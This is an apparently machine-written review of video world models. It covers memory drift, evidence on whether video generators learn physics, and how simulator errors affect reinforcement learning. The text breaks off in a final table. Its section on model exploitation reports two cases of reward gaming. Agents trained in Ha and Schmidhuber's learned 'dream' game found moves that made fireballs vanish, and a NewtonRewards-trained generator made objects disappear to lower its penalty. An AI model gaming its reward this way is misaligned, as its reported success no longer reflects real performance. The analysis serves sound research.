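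A model could learn to recover from bad frames without remembering the original scene. For example, it might turn a blurred kitchen into a sharp but different one. MIND-World, whose training included Self-Forcing, still failed to return to its starting point after moving left and right.

A second remedy is to store earlier frames and feed them back to the model later. Some systems search for frames taken from a similar camera position, and others compress the history into a summary. A search by position can find the wrong frame if the estimated position has drifted. In Ye and colleagues' tests, stored frames reduced the memory error by about 5 per cent in first-person view and 2 per cent in third-person view. But the model followed commands less accurately, with errors in camera rotation increasing by 26 and 29 per cent respectively.

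The third remedy is to build an explicit three-dimensional map and use it to guide each new view. This should help most with new viewpoints, because the map contains the positions of objects, not just pictures of them. But a map built from generated video also contains the video's errors. Wang and colleagues used such maps to keep their agent from hitting walls. They limited each map to the latest stretch of video, because older geometry could conflict with what the model was now showing.

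*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a test in which the user moves an object, looks away and looks back. A model that doesn't keep track of the change may put the object back in its old place. Stored frames or a map from before the move would make this mistake more likely. To keep the world consistent, the memory has to record what the user did as well as what the room looked like.

### Stated limits and restricted access

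Google DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 4 drifts in visual details and object permanence. The company says the drift becomes more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex changes to the prompt, or as the user moves around. The model supports a few minutes of continuous interaction. Google DeepMind also lists interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem and says the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. The company gives no figures for how much drifts or how soon, so an engineer can't tell from these statements whether a two-minute test would be safe to use.

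Independent researchers can't easily find out either. At launch, Genie 4 was available only to testers chosen by the company. Genie 3 is easier to access, and Xu and colleagues tested it, but their longest runs last 60 seconds. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which makes the competing Happy Oyster. Their results don't obviously favour it, since Genie 3 came first in first-person view and Happy Oyster in third-person view. Still, tests by researchers with no product in the comparison would be more convincing.

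The most informative tests can't be run on a model that the public can use only through a website. Si and colleagues could test Genie 3 and Happy Oyster only on complete runs. They couldn't start both models from the same real history and test only the return, because that requires loading recorded frames into a model's memory. If Genie 3 shows the wrong kitchen, they can't tell whether it lost the room from memory or had already drifted before turning back. Wang and colleagues had to rewrite the software for most of the open models they tested so that the agent could send a new action between stretches of video.

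A hosted model may also change without notice, as Sora 2's falling Physics-IQ scores suggest. To test a counterfactual partway through a run, researchers need to save the complete state of the generated world, try one action, restore the state and try another. They can copy that state with an open model. If a website lets them restart only from the opening picture, they can't test what would have happened if the user had turned right instead of left after two minutes.

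## Do the failures show that the models have learned no physics?

In generated videos, balls fall too slowly, colliding blocks lose their momentum, and rooms change while the camera points elsewhere. These failures show that today's video generators don't follow physical laws reliably, but they don't show that the models have learned no physics. There are at least three possible explanations. The models may imitate similar clips from their training data. They may have learned physics that doesn't show in their videos. Or they may have learned only part of the physics, in which case more data or training could supply the rest.

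Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If the models are imitating their training videos, they should fail on scenes unlike anything in those videos. If they have knowledge that their output doesn't show, researchers should be able to detect it inside the network or bring it out by asking for it in another way. If their learning is merely incomplete, training on one kind of motion should also improve related kinds. So far the evidence suggests that the models have learned regularities they can combine and extend a little, but not laws that hold everywhere.

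### Imitation in a simulated world

Outsiders can't check what a commercial generator was trained on, so they can't be sure that a scene is new to it. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own generators from scratch on simulated videos of coloured balls. Each video showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling while moving sideways. The generators had the same basic design as Sora. They received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, enough to show the speed, and generated the rest. Software then compared each ball's velocity with the correct value.

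The generators were almost perfect within the range of sizes and speeds covered in training. For a ball moving at constant speed, the average error was 0.022 for the smallest model, trained on 30,000 videos, and 0.012 for a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos. Correct videos measured the same way had an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high, even though the models needed only a very simple rule, that the ball keeps moving at the speed it already has. Adding data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328 when the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 videos, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million.

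Scale did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulated world, a red ball and four other objects fell and collided. The four objects came from eight types, which allows 70 combinations, and the researchers kept ten of these for testing. People then marked the generated clips that looked physically wrong.

| Model size | Combinations in training | Wrong clips, familiar combinations | Wrong clips, new combinations |
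|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Even the six combinations in the smallest training set included every pair of object types, so the 67 per cent failure rate shows that seeing all the pairs didn't prepare the model for new groups of four. The larger sets also contained more videos, but every model trained for the same number of steps, so the improvement came from greater variety, not longer training.

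Kang and colleagues conclude that their generators imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. In one experiment, the training videos contained only slow and fast balls. The generator tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball to match one of the two groups. In another, all the training balls moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4 units, and the researchers added mirror images of the videos so that balls moved in both directions. In tests, a ball that started moving slowly to the right sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames.

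This reversal clearly violates inertia, but the closest-example explanation doesn't quite fit it. A ball moving right at 1 unit differs by 1.5 units from the slowest rightward training ball and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one. If the model was matching the ball to the training example with the closest velocity, it should have sped the ball up rather than turned it round. The opening frames of a slow ball may be so similar to each other that they only faintly indicate its direction.

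The researchers also tested which properties a generator keeps when no training example matches them all. They trained it on red balls and blue squares, for example, and then showed it a blue ball, which turned into a blue square. The generator made this kind of change in all 1,400 test cases. By testing properties in pairs, they found that colour took priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape. They suggest this may be why commercial generators have trouble preserving an object's shape. That is plausible but untested. Unlike the generator in the experiment, one trained on internet video has had examples of both blue balls and blue squares.

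Simple copying can't explain all of the models' results. When the gap between the slow and fast speeds in the training videos was narrower, the generator produced most of the missing speeds correctly. It also combined events that appeared only separately in training. Some training videos showed a moving square beside a still ball, and others showed a ball bouncing off a wall beside a still square. When both objects moved at once, the generator got both motions right. The models therefore learned something more general than the individual training videos, although it didn't work for speeds outside the training range.

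### Whether later models also fail outside their training

*ACWM-Phys* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that predicts the effects of actions in eight simulated environments. The model did well under its training conditions and worse under new ones, such as scenes with more cubes than it had seen before. Its performance fell more for particles and bending cloth than for simpler scenes, which suggests that the model relied heavily on how things usually look.

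*Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) tested a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's Cosmos on edited scenes. With the ground removed, objects often stayed in the air, and when there were several objects, they merged before touching. The researchers' own simulator, which stores the scene in three dimensions, handled both changes after training only on single objects hitting the ground. The researchers chose examples that favour their method, but the comparison suggests that a model's design affects how far it can generalise.

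The strongest counter-evidence to Kang and colleagues comes from puzzles. In *ViDecide* (2026), video models learned to solve Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, from examples with up to three boxes. They also learned FlowFree, in which the player connects matching colours, on boards of up to 8 by 8 squares. The test puzzles were larger, with four or five boxes or a 9 by 9 board. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time solved 32 to 51 per cent, and further training that included their own videos raised this to between 38 and 74 per cent.

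Kang and colleagues' generators process the whole clip together, so some of their failures may come from that design rather than from learning from video itself. Repeating the rolling-ball experiment with a frame-by-frame model would test this better than the puzzles do. A faster ball requires the model to extend a law to a speed it has never produced, while a larger puzzle needs more of the same legal moves, which is closer to recombining familiar events.

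### Physical quantities inside the network

Researchers look for hidden knowledge with small models called probes. They run videos through a trained network, record the numbers at one of its layers, and train a probe to predict a physical quantity from those numbers. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, so if it accurately predicts the direction of a ball, that direction must be present in the layer in a fairly direct form.

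Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, which are encoders and don't generate clips. The researchers first used pairs of possible and impossible videos from IntPhys, on which the original V-JEPA had done very well. In V-JEPA 2, probes did little better than chance in the early layers. Their accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output.

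Next they used simulated videos of a single ball. Probes could read the ball's speed and acceleration from early layers, but its direction only from about the depth where impossible events became detectable. Blocking short-range attention there, so that each patch of video could no longer use information from nearby moments, reduced accuracy on IntPhys from 78.3 to 51.9 per cent. Accuracy at classifying ordinary pictures fell only from 33.7 to 30.3 per cent. The network therefore depends on a particular stage of processing to extract the information it contains about physical events.

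A conventional physics program stores a ball's velocity once and uses it for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues found no such shared variable. The features that carried direction had little in common with those that separated possible from impossible events. Direction was also spread over dozens of features. Changing one of them left the probe's reading more than 80 degrees from the target direction, while changing all of them together brought it to within half a degree.

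They take this as evidence that the networks use separate, task-specific representations instead of a general physics engine. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because many impossible events in IntPhys involve an object that vanishes or changes shape, and even a physics engine wouldn't need the direction of motion to detect those.

Joseph and colleagues also warn that generators may be organised differently. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) extends the method to a generator, the 13-billion-parameter version of LTX-Video. On a benchmark called MVP, linear probes of V-JEPA scored only 43 to 48 per cent, but probes that could combine information over time scored above 93 per cent. LTX-Video followed the same pattern. This supports the hidden-knowledge explanation, since an earlier benchmark had found LTX-Video's own clips crude. However, a more powerful probe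 can learn more of the physics itself instead of reading it from the model.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out that even a linear probe shows only what someone can decode from a model, not what the model uses. If a ball is at pixel 100, then 110, then 120, its speed is already in the input, and a network could carry that information through many layers without using it to place the ball in the next frame. A stronger test is to remove or change the quantity inside the network and check whether the output changes accordingly. If raising a generator's internal value for speed made the ball in its video move faster by the right amount, the generator would be using that value. Joseph and colleagues' intervention changed only the probe's reading, because their networks don't generate video.

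### Asking Veo 3 in other ways

The right prompt might also bring out hidden knowledge. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on 62 varied tasks that they say it wasn't specifically trained for. They gave it a picture and an instruction, generated 12 videos for each task, and judged the results themselves.

Several of the tasks given to Veo 3 involved physics. A glass sphere rolling through a room correctly showed an inverted image in 92 per cent of the videos, and a mirrored sphere showed an upright one in all of them. A Bunsen burner had the right effect on the material above it in only 25 per cent. Objects fell correctly half the time, both on the earth and on the moon. In the buoyancy task, the prompt said only that a hand lets go of an object. The bottle cap floated, as it should, in 7 of 12 videos, and the rock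 sank in 10 of 12. A generator that made objects float or sink at random would get at least 17 of the 24 right about one time in 30, so this is modest evidence that Veo 3 distinguishes objects that float from objects that sink.

Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any success rate above zero suggests an ability, and that measured performance is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Their best evidence comes from a task that required Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern. Across ten wordings of the same instruction, the success rate varied by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random patterns, so a test that used only the worst wording would have badly underestimated the model.

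But a success rate above zero can also come from luck, especially with many attempts. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of 5 by 5 mazes at least once in ten tries. If each try has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If all the mazes were equally hard, a p of just 14 per cent would be enough to give that result. The software checked which attempt was correct, but someone using the model to predict an unknown outcome can't check this.

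The lower-bound argument also applies to the whole system, not just the video model. Google's software uses a language model to rewrite the prompt before Veo 3 receives it, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model probably solved some tasks, such as a Sudoku. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot-navigation task from the picture alone. They describe no such check for buoyancy, where the language model could supply the answer simply by adding to the prompt that rocks sink.

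### Choosing a formula and generating the motion

*Apple-π* (2026) divides a physics problem into three stages to find where video models go wrong. Its 400 cases cover falling, sliding, circular motion, collisions, and objects at rest or in steady motion. The first frame has masses, speeds and angles written beside the objects.

In the perception stage, the model has two tasks, reproducing the labels and isolating the relevant objects. In the formulation stage, it has to choose the correct formula from four options and write it out. In a separate task, it draws the scene as it should look at a given later moment. In the deduction stage, it generates the motion, and software compares the result with the path the law predicts. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scores the parts that software can't measure. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the five video models and the two best image models.

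| Model | Labels | Objects | Formula | Later state | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.597 | 0.490 | 0.478 | 0.485 | 0.315 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.923 | 0.502 | 0.001 | 0.239 | 0.201 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.408 | 0.357 | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.160 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.645 | 0.257 | 0.009 | 0.275 | 0.149 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.027 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| GPT Image 2 (image model) | 0.921 | 0.719 | 0.824 | 0.651 | 0.406 |
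| Nano Banana 2 (image model) | 0.934 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 0.650 | 0.405 |

The image models fit the hidden-knowledge explanation best. They usually pick and write the right formula but are much worse at showing the motion that follows from it. They have stronger language abilities than a typical video generator, so they may know the formula from text. They also produced only a few still pictures for the motion task, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the video models' scores.

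The formula score is weak evidence of how much physics the video models have learned. Guessing at random among the four options would be right a quarter of the time, yet three of the five models scored below 0.03. They must have failed mainly at producing a readable answer, and *Apple-π* lists unreadable formulas among the common faults.

It is also doubtful that a model must formulate a law before it can generate the motion. VBVR-Wan2.2 almost never produced an acceptable formula but scored higher on motion than Veo 3.1, which often produced one. A person can likewise catch a ball without knowing an equation. The benchmark shows that reading labels, writing formulas and generating motion are different skills, but it doesn't show that a failure in one causes a failure in the next.

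The difficulty isn't just in reading the diagram, because none of the reported scores changed by more than 0.05 when the researchers put the quantities in the text prompt. Seedance 2.0, the best of the video models, did worse on scenes that combined laws, such as a slide down a ramp followed by a throw (0.389), than on scenes with one law (0.450 to 0.510). In that example, any error in the speed at the bottom of the ramp carries over into the throw.

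### Rewarding correct motion

If the models have learned part of the physics, a little extra training should improve their physics considerably. The adapter that improved gravity after training on 100 clips is an encouraging example. Scale alone is less certain to help, since Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude from their paired tests that making a network larger doesn't improve its physical consistency.

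An earlier project, PISA (2025), also focused on falling objects. It introduced 361 real and 60 synthetic videos of objects being dropped, according to *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). PISA's developers first fine-tuned a generator on examples, then rewarded it for matching the outline, depth and motion of the falling object, which trains the model towards a particular correct video. Since PISA covers only free fall, it can't show whether a model that gets better at generating videos of dropped objects also gets better at generating videos of thrown ones.

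Le and colleagues instead rewarded agreement with a law. Their method, NewtonRewards, covers free fall, two kinds of throw, and sliding up and down a ramp. In all five, the acceleration is constant, so the velocity should change by the same amount from each frame to the next. Software estimates the velocity φ in pixels per frame, and training pushes the following quantity towards zero:

φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1)

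A ball that moves at 2, 4 and then 6 pixels per frame gives 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. One that moves at 2, 4 and then 8 gives 8 − 8 + 2 = 2, so it incurs a penalty.

However, the formula also gives zero for many wrong videos, such as those in which a ball falls at a steady 4 pixels per frame, hangs in the air, or falls with the moon's gravity. The method can even favour no motion. Le and colleagues apply the formula to the whole picture, and a small fast ball may cover a given pixel in only one frame. The velocities at that pixel are then 0, 6 and 0, which incurs a large penalty even though the ball's motion may be correct. With this reward alone, the generator could improve its score by making the object disappear.

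Le and colleagues report that objects did vanish in this way, and they added a second reward to prevent it. This reward compares features of the generated video with those of a correct simulation of the event. They call it mass conservation, but it measures similarity of appearance. It keeps the object in the picture, and because the simulation also shows the correct motion, it may be partly responsible for the physics the model learns.

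They trained on 50,000 simulated videos and report improvements over earlier methods, including PISA's, on all five motions. The gains held for heights, speeds and amounts of friction outside the training range, where Kang and colleagues' models failed. But one reported gain is a lower value of the formula above, which is weak evidence of better physics because the method trains the generator to reduce that value. Separate measurements, such as the strength of gravity or the relative timing of two balls, would be more convincing.

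These results also don't show that learning one law helps a model learn another, because the training set included all five motions, and all five follow the same rule of constant acceleration. *Learning to Generate Rigid Body Interactions with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) offers slightly more evidence of such transfer, with examples in which a model trained on colliding objects also produces plausible contact between hands, tools and objects. The falling pencils described earlier are evidence against it, because extra training on pencils that fell left made even upright ones fall left.

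A pendulum would be a good test of whether the adapter's effect transfers to other motion, because its period depends on the same gravity as a fall. The adapter made one generator's falls about 1.9 times as fast. If that generator uses a single internal value for gravity, its pendulums should also swing about 1.9 times as fast. If only the falls changed, the training would have taught it how dropped balls look rather than how strong gravity is.

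### What one failure or a perfect score can prove

A single bad clip shows that a model doesn't always obey a law in that kind of scene, but the model may still have learned the law in some form, because the test result also depends on the prompt, the first frame, chance and the measuring software. Gao and colleagues redrew ambiguous first frames and reworded unclear prompts after trial runs to avoid blaming the model for a fault in the set-up. Chance remains a problem, because a model that gets an event right 30 per cent of the time would still fail in all four of its videos of an experiment about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

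The failures that Kang and colleagues found are harder to excuse. Their generators received no text prompt, the opening frames showed how fast the objects were moving, each scene had only one correct outcome, and the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. But their largest model had 456 million parameters, far fewer than the 14 billion of the larger Wan models, so the result is certain only for small models with narrow training.

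A perfect score doesn't show that a generator always obeys physics. A generator that fails 1 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The score also applies only to scenes chosen in the same way. Kang and colleagues' model would have passed almost any number of tests within its training range, but it failed when the balls moved faster or slower than in training.

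Each test also checks only some properties of the motion. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. A ball that went up and down in two straight lines could have the same ratio. Gao and colleagues state that any property they don't measure remains unverified.

The prompt can cause a false pass as well as a false failure. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a generated video in which an apple falls. The apple may fall because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene, or because the prompt included the fall.

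The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but that they don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. This fits the evidence but leaves open how general those regularities are. Where training examples are plentiful, a model that fills in between remembered cases produces nearly the same videos as one that applies a law. Success there is therefore weak evidence of an internal world model, much weaker than success far from the training data. Only a commercial generator's developers can say which scenes are far from its training data.

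## When do physical errors spoil training or planning?

An engineer who trains a robot in a generated world needs to know how much the simulation's errors will worsen the robot's performance in the real world, but doesn't need to settle what the video model has learned. The theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, can explain much of why some physical errors ruin an agent while others have no effect.

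A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and some maximum R, for example 1 for every moment that a robot keeps a tray level. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The policy's value V is the expected total of these discounted rewards. The highest possible value is R/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99 and R = 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent has to consider, which is also 100 in this example.

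### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how badly a simulator can misjudge a policy. Suppose that in every situation, and for every action, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are within ε of the true ones in total variation. This is the distance D that Pu and colleagues used for falling pencils and other events with several outcomes. If the simulator also gets the rewards right, then for any policy

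|V(real) − V(simulated)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

At worst, a wrong prediction can make the agent lose all the reward it could still have collected, which is γR/(1 − γ). A wrong prediction has probability ε and can happen again at every later step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, an error of ε = 0.01 gives a limit of 99 out of a possible 100, so there is almost no guarantee even for a simulator that puts 99 per cent of the probability in the right place at each step. With ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.99, and the simulated value is a good estimate of the real one.

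Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classic formula is too pessimistic. It lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1 per cent of the probability at every step, so after 100 steps all of it would be in the wrong place. In fact, at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability is still in the right place after t steps, or 37 per cent after 100. Their limit is

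R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which gives 49.7 for ε = 0.01 and 0.98 for ε = 0.0001. If the agent also chooses its policy in the simulator, the possible loss doubles, because the simulator may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it picks. At ε = 0.01 the agent could then lose 99.5 of the 100.

Lobel and Parr's limit can't be lowered, because they found a case that reaches it. In the real world of their example, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever. In the simulator, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing and can't get out. To do this much damage, every error has to push the value in the same direction, remove all future reward and be permanent. Most errors don't meet all these conditions. If a simulator sometimes shows a cup a few centimetres out of place, a robot that looks before it reaches will lose very little reward.

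The lemma also assumes that the simulator is equally bad everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator, though its constant is twice as large. Badly simulated water therefore matters little if the robot never goes near the sink. If a robot spends 1 per cent of its time in places where ε is 0.01, and the simulator is exact everywhere else, the average error is 0.0001 and the limit falls from 99 to 1.98.

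Total variation is also hard to apply to video because it measures how much probability a model puts on the wrong states, but not how different those states are from the right ones. If every distinct picture counts as a state, a model that always draws a ball one pixel too high has an error of 1, the same as a model that makes the ball disappear. The lemma is therefore useful for video only after someone has decided which differences between pictures matter.

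### How an agent learns to cheat

So far the policy has been fixed. Training changes it, always towards a higher simulated value, which is the real value plus the simulator's error. Suppose 100 policies are all really worth 50, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The policy that looks best will typically seem to be worth about 62.5. With 10,000 policies, that figure rises to about 69. If the policies also differ in real value, training can select a poor one because the simulator greatly overestimates its value.

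This is model exploitation, which *RENEW* (2026) calls the central vulnerability of learning inside a model. A longer search or a better optimiser makes it worse. A low average error over visited situations is no longer reassuring, because training may lead the agent to the situations where the simulator is wrong.

The best-known example comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. They used a video game in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player tries to stay alive. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. An agent then practised only in this predicted game, which they called a dream.

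In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, or that made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Neither works in the real game. Unusually, the agent could read the network's internal state as well as the predicted picture, which made it easier to find actions that made the predictions go wrong.

Ha and Schmidhuber tried to fix this by adding randomness. The network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice among them is. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

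| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived nearly to the end in the dream but did slightly worse than random moves in the real game. Cheating can't explain the result at 0.10, because the network had stopped producing fireballs whatever the agent did, leaving it no danger to practise on. That fault needs a different fix from cheating. The simulator has to include the danger, whereas an agent that has found a trick needs a simulator in which the trick is unreliable.

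Higher temperatures helped with both. They brought the fireballs back and made the next frame less predictable, so an agent could no longer rely on a particular movement to put a fireball out, but they didn't make the network more accurate. At 1.15, the dream was harder than the real game, and training in it produced a more robust agent. At 1.30, it was too hard to learn from. Finding the best temperature required testing in the real game, and testing five badly trained policies costs much more on a robot than in a video game.

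Another remedy is to find the simulator's weak points with policies that exploit them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) ran such policies on real robots, recorded what happened, and trained the simulator on the new data. They did this seven times for a humanoid robot.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers in Edinburgh and at Stanford, argues that no such repair can be complete. The researchers call a simulator exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from their real-world ranking. They prove that every simulator whose ranking differs at all from the real one is exploitable, unless it values all policies equally. The proof covers any set of policies that includes all small adjustments to some policy, and it still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal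 policies.

The result is less alarming than the title suggests, because it shows only that a reversed pair exists, not that an optimiser will find it or that the reversal is large. Reversing the order of two policies worth 80.00 and 80.01 would count. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they assume a finite number of states and actions, which isn't true of a real setting such as a kitchen.

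Their more practical result concerns large reversals. Let c be the largest reversal an engineer can tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1. The simulator can't reverse two policies by more than c in both worlds as long as

1/(1 − γ) < √(c/ε)

For c = 1, this allows an effective horizon of 10 steps when ε is 0.01 and 100 steps when ε is 0.0001 (the exact formula gives 11 and 101). A simulator must be 100 times as accurate for the agent to plan safely ten times as far ahead. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead, acts, and then observes the real world again can therefore tolerate much larger errors than a policy trained on long rollouts.

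### Why wrong water may do no harm

All these limits count every error in the simulator's predicted probabilities as if it mattered. The opposing argument is that a simulator only needs to be right about what affects the value of the policies being considered.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. To estimate how good a situation s is, an agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what may come next:

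r + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)

Here p(s′) is the probability of the next state s′, and v(s′) is that state's value. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation always gives the same answer in both.

Suppose a robot is sorting boxes when a bucket tips over. The water is equally likely to run left or right, but the simulator always shows it running left. The total variation distance between the simulated and true outcomes is 0.5, which is a very large error by the standard of the simulation lemma. If the robot can still earn a reward of 80 in either case, the error makes no difference, because the true average and the simulator's estimate are both 80. If water on the right would soak the boxes and reduce the reward to 60, the true average would be 70, and the same error would make the estimate 10 too high.

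Grimm and colleagues also prove that ordinary training, which maximizes the probability of the recorded transitions, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. A network with limited capacity uses some of it on details that don't matter. They trained models both ways on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task. Policies learned in the value-equivalent models did better, particularly when the models had little capacity. They see the same principle behind MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

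Grimm and colleagues also derive a limit to this argument. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the real world, until only a perfect one does. A company that builds a simulator for one sorting robot can ignore water, but one that sells a general world simulator can excuse far fewer errors because it doesn't know whether its customers will be sorting boxes, mopping floors or pouring drinks.

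Badly drawn water can also mislead a robot through its camera, even when the water has no effect on the boxes. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) points out that when a policy chooses its actions from generated pictures, an error in them can change both the predicted outcome and the next action. For example, a robot that mistakes a badly drawn reflection for an obstacle will steer around it.

### Better predictions, worse control

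If only some errors matter, a model that predicts better on average may still lead to worse actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared how accurately each model predicted the next step with the reward earned by a controller using it. Higher accuracy tended to go with higher reward when accuracy was measured on recordings of expert performance, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the whole range of possible situations.

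They then tried to lower the reward without making the model's predictions less accurate on the test data. They started with a pole-balancing model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score rose slightly. Most of the planned movements hardly changed, but a small error at one moment was enough to spoil the control.

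The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good control, but because the researchers were looking for a bad model, it doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. More broadly, a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions.

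Lambert and colleagues made a model concentrate on the path the agent should take by giving less weight to errors far from an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce. But when they trained only on points very close to the path, control got worse, because the model was no use once the pole strayed a little. A simulator for a robot that carries cups therefore has to be accurate about cups that start to tip as well as cups that stay upright. Weighting errors this way also requires knowing the best path in advance, which is usually what the engineer wants to find out.

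In conventional simulators, too, more detailed physics doesn't always improve training. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained navigation policies for three four-legged robots in two simulators and tested them in the real world. A simple model of how the robots move, based on real measurements, worked better than detailed physics. The detailed simulation ran slowly, so the robots got less practice, and the policies adapted to inaccuracies in the simulated physics. The difference in practice makes it hard to say how much of the result is due to wrong physics. Navigating a building also depends much less on exact forces than gripping or throwing does.

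### A catching robot and a tidying robot

An error in how a ball falls can make one policy fail and barely affect another. A ball dropped from 1.25 metres lands after √(2h/g) seconds, which is 0.50 seconds on Earth. In a simulated world with roughly Martian gravity (3.7 m/s²), it takes 0.82 seconds. Most of the video generators in the earlier tests made balls fall at least that slowly.

A robot that learned to catch in this world would close its hand about 0.32 seconds after the real ball had hit the floor. Even a much smaller error would make it miss. The real ball arrives at almost 5 metres per second, so it crosses a grip 10 centimetres deep in 0.02 seconds. A robot that aims for the middle of that interval can be off by at most 0.01 seconds, or 2 per cent of the fall time. Because fall time is inversely proportional to the square root of gravity, the simulator's gravity has to be right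 to within about 4 per cent.

A tidying robot waits until the ball has stopped, picks it up and puts it in a box. If the simulated ball falls too slowly, the robot waits an extra third of a second but learns an equally good policy. It needs the ball to stop in a plausible place and stay there until it is picked up. A simulator with perfect gravity in which one ball in ten vanished behind the sofa would therefore be better for training a robot to catch balls, but worse for training one to tidy them.

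Speeding up the whole simulated world by a fixed factor wouldn't fix the catching policy, because the slowdown in the generated falls varied from scene to scene. Experiments on people suggest that giving the robot a camera to watch the ball wouldn't automatically fix it either. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* describes a space shuttle experiment in which astronauts tried to catch an object that came down towards them at a constant speed of 0.7 to 2.7 metres per second. They moved too early, as if gravity were still speeding it up, and *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* reports that they were still doing so after 15 days. *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality* found that people were late when a simulated target accelerated faster than on Earth, as a robot trained in weak gravity would be. In other virtual-reality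 experiments, people adapted to a new gravity within a few trials, though they remained less accurate than under the earth's. A robot trained under many different gravities might learn to rely on what it sees, much as training in an unpredictable dream made Ha and Schmidhuber's agent more robust.

### Which tests matter for which use

For other tasks, an engineer can likewise ask which events change the reward, how large an error in those events the policy can tolerate, and which test measures that error. The table applies these questions to six uses.

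| Use | Errors that would change the result | Most relevant tests | Errors that may do little harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching or throwing | wrong fall times | gravity in metres and seconds | liquids that flow wrongly |
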